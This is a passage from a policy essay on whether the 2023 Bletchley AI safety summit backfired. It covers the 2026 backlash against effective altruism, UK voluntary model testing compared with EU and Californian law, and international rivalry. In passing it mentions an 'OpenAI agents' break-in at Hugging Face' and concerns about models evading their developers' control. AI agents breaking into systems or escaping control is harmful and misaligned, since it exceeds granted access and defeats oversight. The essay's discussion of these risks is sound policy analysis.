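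The dispute over Anthropic grew out of these connections. Moskovitz had invested in the company early, an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would go to his philanthropy. Scribner notes that neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. By November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, was attacking a "doomer industrial complex" of EA-funded groups. Open Philanthropy answered in Fortune (2025) that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about the risks.

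### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts on X had 173 million views by late September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Dario Amodei urged slower development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

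Opponents reacted within days. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who called Coxon's posts the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Thayer pointed out that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both funded AI safety groups and held shares in Anthropic. Musk replied that someone had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op", although he also supported slowing down.

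The US government then joined in, with a Pentagon account posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to force the American military into submission. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that AI taking over the world was "a hoax". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials as casting effective altruists as the enemy. Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing only three months earlier, so he was mocking the fear of AI while keeping some precautions.

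Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts with the help of AI tools and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, an American non-profit that tests models. Versions of all nine had appeared before Coxon's resignation, but they suddenly became more common after it. The accounts that spread them included those of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and industry-linked political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

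The timing is good evidence of what set the attacks off but weaker evidence of coordination, because people who already agree often post the same thing on the same day. Johnston also sides with the campaigners and searched for accounts promoting the narrative, so his sample can't show how much of the hostility came from elsewhere. He does report that some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to industry, and that a few belonged to people on the left who thought the warnings were hype.

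Forlini suggests why EA was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of EA's members leaned left, three-quarters were white and more than two-thirds were men. Some members had also argued for open borders. Opponents of regulation could attack EA on these grounds without discussing whether the models were dangerous.

### Did anyone mention Britain?

If the Bletchley framing had helped to turn Washington against EA, some of the attackers would probably have mentioned it. They had several British connections to cite. Two Oxford philosophers founded EA. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, was the first partner on the British taskforce's list. Sunak had become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, and ACOBA, the watchdog for former ministers' jobs, reviewed the appointment in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Andy Burnham told the House of Commons in the week of Coxon's resignation that AI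 posed "risks to national security".

Yet none of the attacks that Scribner, Forlini, Ough and Johnston quote mentions Bletchley, AISI or a British adviser. The attacks name Anthropic, OpenAI, METR, Moskovitz and the Democrats. Tallinn, who is Estonian, is the only foreign donor they name, and Thayer objected to his investment in Anthropic.

The four articles quote only a small part of a much larger dispute, so this evidence is suggestive at most. As a rough illustration, suppose there was a 60% chance that at least one of the quoted attacks would mention Britain if the British framing had materially contributed to the campaign, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. Finding no mention would then lower the estimated probability that it had contributed from, say, 30% to 16%. American politicians do sometimes name Britain, as Senator Ted Cruz did in a 2024 letter about a British non-profit, but in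 2026 they had better targets at home.

### The public was worried anyway

Politico's September poll gives little sign that the association, whatever its origin, damaged the cause of AI safety, for example by making voters dismiss the warnings. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's. More people wanted to pause development (48%) than to continue it (31%). About half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

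This poll can't show whether concern has grown since officials began attacking EA, although Forlini cites it as a sign that it has. The pollster, Public First, questioned its 2,064 respondents between 13 and 15 September, just as the Pentagon was posting its slogan, so few of them can have had time to react to the campaign. They had, however, just lived through a week of headlines about Coxon. The reported results also don't include a question about EA, and without an earlier round for comparison, there is no way to tell whether the figure of 63% would have been higher without Bankman-Fried.

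Later surveys also found that the public was worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) described concern in both parties about jobs and little confidence that either party could manage AI. The surveys worded their questions differently, so the results can't be read as a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that hostility to EA made the public stop caring.

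The gap between the parties may be more damaging. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That 24-point gap compares with 10 points in Politico's poll, though much of the difference could come from the questions, since YouGov asked about AI's risks in general. If the gap widens, it would be the kind of politicisation that Critch and Krueger warned about in 2020. Officials who present AI safety as a left-wing cult would be a much more likely cause than a British summit three years earlier.

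### Too close to the companies

EA also has critics who want AI regulated or even stopped. Their distrust may matter more to the safety cause than Hegseth's, because they would otherwise be its allies. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

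The British science writer Philip Ball thinks the industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complained that reporters had barely asked where Coxon's claims came from. He wrote that the claims were old and that high-profile summits had already discussed them. In that account, the Bletchley summit was part of a long period in which the companies set the terms of debate.

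In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long been sympathetic to EA, replied to the strongest version of this suspicion, that the warnings are a corporate plot. He first points to experts outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Several people who left the companies, including Coxon, gave up or risked a lot of money to speak. Alexander then shows that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

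This refutes the idea that companies invented the fear to raise their share prices. It is weaker evidence against the milder complaint that a small, closely connected group has had too much say. Amodei debated Eliezer Yudkowsky and other AI safety enthusiasts in 2013, which shows that he was sincere, but also that the connections go back at least that far. People can sincerely believe in a danger and still fund one another's work on it and own shares in a company that would gain from certain rules. Alexander presents Bengio as an independent expert with no major AI company behind him, but The Citizens objected to Google's funding of his institute.

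Two appointments at Anthropic have given new grounds for the suspicion in Britain since 2023. Sunak took a post there first, and in 2026 Clifford, who had helped to organise the summit, became managing director of international affairs. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* reports that Clifford at first meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research agency with £800 million to hand out, and offered only to withdraw from matters involving Anthropic. After protests he said he would step down, but remain for six months as interim chair. The article doesn't mention EA. It objects to people who make AI policy going on to work for the firms the policy concerns, and calls for a legally binding gap between the two jobs.

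A job taken in 2025 or 2026 is very weak evidence of why Sunak or Clifford acted as they did in 2023, but it does make the old accusation easier to believe. The British government is to blame for this small, partial backfire. Sunak could have published every adviser's interests in as much detail as Hogarth's, and put one or two of the summit's critics on the board, without cutting any of the taskforce's tests. Spiked would presumably have sneered at the summit anyway, but The Citizens would have had fewer questions to ask.

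## Did voluntary testing take the place of binding UK law?

Three years after the Bletchley summit, Britain had no law specific to frontier AI that required companies to show the government a model, report an accident or hold back a release. Some people who want such a law blame Sunak's initial response to a warning about catastrophe, which was to set up an institute that tests models with their developers' consent. They suspect the institute made a law seem less necessary.

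The argument that voluntary testing took the place of binding law has three steps. AI companies offer the government early access to their models. Ministers can then tell Parliament that the state is already acting on the danger, which makes a bill less urgent. The institute that tests the models needs the companies' goodwill to continue, so it has a reason not to press for powers they would resent. None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith. If the argument is right, the safety framing did backfire, because the government itself considers weak control over dangerous models a harm.

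It is about as plausible that voluntary testing makes a later law much better, even if it may delay that law a little. A parliament that wants to require companies to test whether their models help people make biological weapons, for example, needs to know what such a test involves, how long it takes and which results are worrying. Hardly any British officials knew this in 2023. An institute that runs the tests for a few years learns it, and also trains the staff a regulator would later need.

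If voluntary testing took the place of law, we would expect ministers to have cited the testing when they delayed a bill, and interest in a bill to have revived when companies refused access. If testing instead helped prepare for law, we would expect ministers to have used AISI's work to justify and design the rules they did propose. There is some evidence for both accounts.

### The preference for light rules came first

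Sunak's government chose its approach to AI law before it adopted the frontier-safety framing. Its white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators would apply them, with the data-protection authority covering AI that handles personal data and the medicines regulator covering AI in medical devices. The government proposed no AI regulator or AI law. It expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but this would not have bound companies.

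The simplest version of the claim therefore fails, because the framing can't have created a preference that ministers already held seven months before the summit. The framing could still have prolonged that preference.

The focus on frontier safety may also have weakened the government's opposition to an AI law. The white paper's system suits AI that has one use. A model that writes code, gives medical advice and drafts contracts falls to several regulators at once, and none of them is responsible for whether it can help somebody build a weapon. In February 2024, the government discussed this problem in its response to the consultation on the white paper, and sketched binding requirements that might one day apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once governments understood the risks better, but it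 set no date. Still, ten months after the white paper, a government that had wanted no AI law was discussing one for the same models that it had convened the Bletchley summit to discuss.

In the same month, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, as SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities and near-term risks. Tech Monitor noted that the criticism surprised industry observers, who thought of the government as hands-off. The committee and the observers were both right, since ministers talked a great deal about safety but regulated very little. This gives some support to the idea that voluntary testing displaced binding law, because a government that already looks strict has less need to pass a law to prove that it is strict.

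The peers also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they asked for safeguards against it at AISI and in its parent department. Their warning is close to the third step of the critics' argument, but the peers did not conclude that AISI had already become lenient.

### What the companies promised and what they did

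The testing agreement of 2 November 2023 covered Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed with a group of governments that states should help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The text set no deadlines or penalties and did not define access. The missing definition matters because access can mean a few days with a finished chatbot or several weeks with a version without safeguards, and testers usually need the latter to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model.

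By April 2024 the agreement was going badly, according to Politico. Only Google DeepMind had let AISI do anything like testing before a full release. Anthropic had released a new family of models in March without such testing, and OpenAI and Meta were preparing models that AISI hadn't seen. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but hard to put into practice. The companies also worried that if they gave Britain access, any other government could ask for the same.

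Access improved within months. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it that June. By the end of the year, AISI and its American counterpart had published joint pre-release tests of an updated version of that model and of OpenAI's o1. Google, however, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and *Time* reported that AISI received the model only afterwards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek never joined the Bletchley agreement.

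The voluntary system worked better than its first six months suggested, but each company decided how far to cooperate on each model. Companies no longer did all the marking of their own homework, in Hogarth's terms, but they still chose when to submit models for testing.

The most serious failure of voluntary testing came in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI regained access after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted. Only Parliament could give it a legal right to see models. In his written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described a few weeks of diplomacy in which officials tried to persuade the companies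 and the US government, at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A British statute might not have prevented this. Most of the companies are American, and a request from the White House would probably still have mattered more to them than a British fine. If Parliament made access a condition of offering a model in Britain, a company could comply by launching later there, and AISI would then see the model after Americans had been using it for weeks. The law would mainly have helped companies negotiate with Washington, because they could have cited their legal duty to AISI as a reason for saying no.

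### The bill that never arrived

Labour had promised to replace the voluntary arrangement. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would legally require companies to share the results of their safety tests. The party's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bletchley had some influence on this wording. A party concerned mainly with problems such as biased hiring software would probably not have limited its law to a handful of companies.

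Labour won the election, but in the King's Speech of July 2024 the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, and it named no AI bill. In November Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would come within the next year. The bill would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. He also said the existing agreements were working, which is consistent with the view that voluntary testing displaced legislation, but he said this while promising a law.

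The bill then slipped repeatedly, and reporters and politicians gave different reasons each time.

| When | What happened to the bill | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Labour sources told the *Guardian* that a bill due before Christmas would not appear before the summer | A wish to align with Trump's administration, and fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies |
| June 2025 | Kyle put it off until at least 2026 and planned a broader one | A dispute with the House of Lords over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, which the broader bill would also cover |
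| June 2026 | A peer told the Lords that ministers had "hesitated" on AI safety law | Fear of impeding growth |
| Early autumn 2026 | Narayan saw no need for a bill on superintelligence | Copyright law and a lack of computing power supposedly ruled it out in Britain already |

The argument for growth recurred throughout. In January 2025 the government accepted an AI Opportunities Action Plan by Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise Bletchley, and made AI central to its hopes for the economy. A year later a speaker in the Lords complained that companies had to prepare for heavy-handed rules while the government left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the June debate, the peer who described the government as afraid of impeding growth said that it pointed to Europe as a warning (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, began with AI's potential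 for science, public services and productivity before turning to security (Parallel Parliament).

According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that UK copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. Rights holders can bring a civil claim against a developer who trains on their work without a licence, but that is not a ban on training.

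Even a real UK ban would do little about the models that worried people in 2026, because they came from abroad. The photo agency Getty had the same problem when it sued the British firm Stability AI. It dropped its claim about training after accepting that it had no evidence that any took place in Britain.

None of these reasons is that AISI's tests had made a law unnecessary, which counts against the displacement story but doesn't refute it. Testing may have made delay more comfortable without anyone citing it. AISI had its best access in late 2024, when the bill also began to slip. But Trump won his election in the same weeks, and the *Guardian*'s sources talked about him.

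The failures of access provide a second check. If voluntary testing had been the main thing holding back a law, ministers should have responded to at least one of the failures before September 2026. Kyle made Labour's promise two months before Politico reported the poor start in April 2024, so that report can't explain it. When Google withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro until after its release, the parliamentarians complained but ministers produced no bill. Only the American intervention of September 2026 came just before a move towards legislation, and that month had many other causes for alarm.

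### A clause in the cyber bill

Britain's first serious attempt to bind AI developers came in a bill that updates the rules on the computer networks of essential services. Ministers announced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in July 2024 and introduced it in November 2025. The services include drinking water, transport, energy, health and data centres, according to the government's policy paper *Power to direct regulated entities* (2026). The paper concerns a power in the bill that would let a minister order the operators of these services to act against an imminent or live threat to national security.

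Ministers kept AI developers out of the bill at first. In a debate, the minister Narayan said the bill's scope was "tight" because it covered services whose failure could threaten life. Just before that, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, he had praised AISI's work on the risks of AI agents and said that the quality of public and private expertise had to be a significant part of the protection. This is the best example for the view that voluntary testing displaced binding law, because a minister mentioned the testers while defending the bill's limits. But he also gave a separate reason for those limits, which governments had also given for earlier network-security rules.

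By May 2026, however, ministers were using AISI's voluntary tests as part of their case for binding rules, as the more hopeful account predicts. The technology department promised to continue the cybersecurity bill as a priority in the new session of Parliament and warned that AI allowed cyberattacks at a speed and scale that had been impossible a year before. MLex's *UK cybersecurity reform imposing tighter rules to feature in new legislative agenda* (2026) reports that the department pointed to AISI's work on the cyber risks of Mythos and GPT 5.5.

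In September the government widened its plans. On the 4th, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national-security risks. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut dangerous systems down. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI became public only on the 24th, so it can't have prompted these proposals. Mythos or the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, both earlier in the year, is a more likely cause.

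The loss of access may still have added urgency. On 12 October, the day after the *Telegraph* reported that AISI had its access back, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the cyber bill could cover AI cyber risks and loss of control. They would look at, among other things, how organisations identify and report near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He had dismissed the idea of a bill only a week or two earlier, although he was talking then about superintelligence rather than hospitals and power stations.

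The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), a critic, argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests and impose sanctions on those that refused.

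Both descriptions may be accurate, because a broad power can have a modest official purpose. The clause's main limit is that it reaches developers through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, the law could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. It apparently would not cover a developer with no customers among essential services, or a model that a company still keeps for its own use. The first gap is probably small, since hospitals, banks and utilities use the leading models or products built on them. The second is more serious, because AISI's recent warnings concern what companies do with AI internally before anyone else sees it.

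Smith also objected to the procedure, with good reason. Ministers had added the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes to the bill, and Smith expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. In 2024, Labour had promised a bill on the most powerful models. More than two years later, the nearest thing to it was an amendment to a bill about network security, and much of its effect would depend on regulations that nobody had yet written.

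### The committee's ten gaps

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, praised AISI's work as invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* and credited voluntary cooperation with making it possible. But the MPs found that such cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

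They listed ten gaps:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. It has no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' claims about safety.
4. Companies face too few controls on how they train and contain models and use them internally before release.
5. They do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
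6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or stop a release.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that no one can reverse, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack enough protection.

Better voluntary testing could narrow the gaps on access, verification and evidence before release. It could do very little about the other seven gaps, which need Parliament or ministers to decide who must do what and who is liable when things go wrong. So even a perfect AISI would have been a poor substitute for a law. The MPs agreed their report on 10 November, three weeks after ministers tabled the clause, and still listed access, incident reporting and the power to stop a release as gaps. Either they were describing the law as it stood, or they thought the clause did less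 than Smith feared.

The MPs wanted a regulator separate from AISI. This would remove much of the conflict in the third step of the critics' argument, because the scientists who depend on companies' cooperation would not have to punish those companies. There is little sign that the conflict has kept AISI quiet. Its staff are civil servants, who do not campaign for bills in public, so their silence on legislation would be little evidence of the conflict's influence. The letter AISI sent Burnham at the end of November was also not written to please the companies.

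The title of the committee's report responds to the growth argument. Its members cited estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that this depends on people trusting AI enough to use it. It is hard to know how much a law would increase that trust. But by late 2026 the committee, made up of seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, was arguing for binding rules as a way to achieve growth, whereas ministers had spent two years treating the two as competing goals.

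The committee also recommended a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, alongside targeted rules for known risks. That programme is much larger than the one Labour promised in 2024 and would take much longer to pass. The fight over copyright in 2025 showed that an AI bill can be delayed when ministers add more subjects to it.

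### What Brussels and Sacramento did instead

The European Union and California both passed binding rules on frontier models while Britain delayed its own. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five weeks after the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them.

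California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The act took effect in January 2026.

| | UK | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | By the company's consent | Not routine, but the Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | None |
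| Managing severe risks | Voluntary commitments | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce them | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

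The Californian law is harder to reconcile with the view that talk of catastrophe leads away from legislation. State legislators wrote it around "catastrophic risk", which they defined roughly as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dangers they had in mind, including help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control, were almost exactly the ones that worried Sunak.

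The comparison also shows that testing and law serve different purposes. At its best, AISI had more than 100 technical specialists regularly working on unreleased models, which neither the EU nor California gave its officials. Britain had better tests than either but imposed no duties on companies, though nothing in AISI's design stopped Parliament from adding them.

Bargaining power and politics more likely explain the difference. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and California is home to most of the leading companies. Britain has fewer than 70 million people and only one leading frontier developer, Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. British ministers could reasonably fear that companies would keep their models out of a smaller market.

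Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames the British delays on regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% must come from something else, such as data protection, online safety rules or commercial choice. The gap between Britain and the EU, four releases in a hundred, gives some idea of what a binding law might do, though the AI Act is only one of several European laws that could explain it. Delays on that scale would be a drawback, especially if they affected a model that British banks need for finding security flaws, but the gap doesn't look large enough to rule out a law.

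Voluntary testing probably made it a little easier for ministers to wait, especially in the winter of 2024–25, when the tests were going well and the bill was supposedly almost ready. That would be a partial backfire, delaying legislation by some months. It is hard to argue for a longer delay, because even the cyber bill, which had broad support and a narrow purpose, took over two years to get from announcement to its last stages in the Lords. A Bletchley summit that gave equal weight to jobs, bias and copyright would probably not have produced a law sooner, given what happened when Kyle broadened his bill. A summit about security alone might have done slightly better, since ministers finally sought powers over AI developers when they could present them as protection for hospitals and power stations.

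## Did it sharpen competition between nations?

Most of the companies that build frontier AI are in the United States and China, so Britain could not have made the technology safe with a law of its own and needed other governments to cooperate. Some critics think the framing of 2023 made that harder, though for different reasons. Some say the summit set off a contest to lead AI governance. Others say that ministers who called AI immensely powerful made other governments want to own it. Still others say that talk of weapons and loss of control turned AI into a matter of national security, where states share less.

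### The American announcements at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, US vice-president Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London instead of at Bletchley Park. In her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she announced the US AI Safety Institute, said that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on military AI, and said she hoped Biden's domestic policies would "serve as a model for global policy". US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo also announced the institute at Sunak's summit, less than a week after he had announced a British one.

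Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, complained in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* accused the Americans of upstaging Britain.

The same Bloomberg article weakens the story. In it, a British official said Washington had told London about its institute months before and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sandle and Holton of Reuters reported that Raimondo used the same speech to promise a formal partnership with the British institute. Bloomberg quoted her as saying "we will compete as nations", but she was arguing for cooperation. In the version quoted by *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), she said that even while nations compete vigorously,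 they must look for global solutions. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, Meyer (2023) couldn't see how either country had lost.

The two institutes then worked together more closely than they had first planned. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum, described in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. They agreed to align their scientific methods, share information about models and explore staff exchanges, and they intended to run at least one joint test on a model that was already public. They soon tested unreleased models together (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

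Britain wanted to lead on AI governance long before 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a 2017 government strategy that promised to "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". A year later, a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to take place by the end of 2019. The committee thought the real risks of AI were mundane, so the ambition didn't depend on fear of catastrophe.

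The Bletchley summit probably affected when other governments announced their AI policies, since governments like to bring something of their own to a summit. Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, and on 30 October the G7 published its code of conduct and Biden signed his executive order on AI. But this kind of competition did little harm to Britain's aims, since its main result was a second institute testing the same models as Britain's. Britain was also in no position to start a contest for supremacy. Bloomberg put 2022 investment in Britain's AI industry at $4.4 billion, less than a third of China's and less than a tenth of America's.

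### When would a warning start a race?

It would be more serious if warnings about AI's power had made governments race to build it. Whether they should have that effect depends on the kind of power. Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up its AI programme. Racing raises its chance of getting there first by $\Delta p$, and being first is worth $V$. Racing also raises the chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, including the winner, by $\Delta q$, and the disaster would cost that government $L$. Racing pays if

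$$\Delta p \cdot V > \Delta q \cdot L$$

In a made-up example, racing adds 20 percentage points to a government's chance of winning a prize worth 100, so the expected gain is 20. A government that does not believe racing could lead to disaster will race. If it instead thinks racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster with a loss of 500, the expected loss is 25, which exceeds the gain, so it should hold back.

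Telling governments that AI is powerful therefore raises $V$ and encourages a race, while telling them that nobody may be able to control it raises $L$ and discourages one. Warnings about misuse can also raise $V$, because if a hostile state could use AI to attack power grids, falling behind looks worse and being ahead looks more valuable. Sunak gave all these warnings in one speech, so a foreign minister could have taken it as a reason to race or a reason to hold back. The formula also leaves out mistrust. Two governments may both prefer to hold back and still race because neither can check what the other is doing.

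### What the investment plans of 2025 argued

Britain, the United States and France all announced large AI plans within a month of each other in early 2025. If the safety framing had made governments want to own AI, they would likely have justified these plans by pointing to the extraordinary power of frontier models.

| Plan | What it involved | Main public argument |
|---|---|---|
| UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, 13 January | At least 20 times more public computing capacity by 2030, and a unit to build up "sovereign" AI | Growth, better public services and influence over how AI develops |
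| US Stargate project, 21 January | Up to $500 billion of private money over four years for OpenAI's data centres | Jobs, and keeping the technology in America instead of China |
| French investments, announced for the Paris summit in February | €109 billion, mostly private | A place for France and Europe in the AI economy |

The British plan comes closest to what the critics describe. Its author, the Bletchley organiser Matt Clifford, wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He argued for national champions partly because they would give the country a say in AI's values and safety. When technology secretary Peter Kyle introduced the plan, he said Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety", according to Ritchie and colleagues. So at least one government used its record on safety to argue for a bigger national industry.

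But the safety work probably didn't give ministers the idea. They had already promised "sovereign capabilities" when they announced their taskforce in April 2023. Ritchie and colleagues trace the ambition to a 2021 national strategy that aimed to make Britain "a global AI superpower". At that time, the government's main regulatory worries were bias, transparency and jobs.

Macron wanted the data centres in France, but the French plan had little to do with ownership. Much of the money came from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Macron compared the total investment with Stargate, not with anything Britain had done.

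The most direct argument that AI's power calls for a national effort came from an American commission that advises Congress on China. In November 2024 it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Kraus quotes its goal of "racing to and acquiring" AI that could outperform the best human minds at every task. The commissioners clearly took talk of superhuman AI seriously, and in terms of the formula they saw a very large $V$ and not much $L$. But they didn't need a British prime minister to introduce them to the idea, because by then they could have heard it from OpenAI, whose chief executive had been talking to Congress about it since May 2023.

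### Chips and DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or American equipment for making them, without a licence. It wanted to keep China from using the chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

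The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out and almost thirteen months before the Bletchley summit, so the most important act of AI rivalry between the two countries cannot have been a reaction to Bletchley. The department tightened the rules in October 2023, two weeks before the summit, to cover weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version. Gina Raimondo, who ran the department, promised global solutions at Bletchley while it was restricting chip exports to China, whose government also attended.

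The rivalry had older sources too. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the plan was partly prompted by AlphaGo, a program built by the London laboratory DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. In 2021 a US commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". DeepMind may therefore have done more to start China's AI drive than the Bletchley Park summit did to speed it up.

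In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models and that anyone could download. Kraus notes that the news caused record losses in Nvidia's shares and that an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The American reaction to R1 explains the mood in Paris two weeks later better than anything Sunak said in 2023. It can't explain everything, because Britain's plan and Stargate both came out before Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January. But governments reacted to what a rival had built, and they would probably have done so even if no minister had mentioned extinction.

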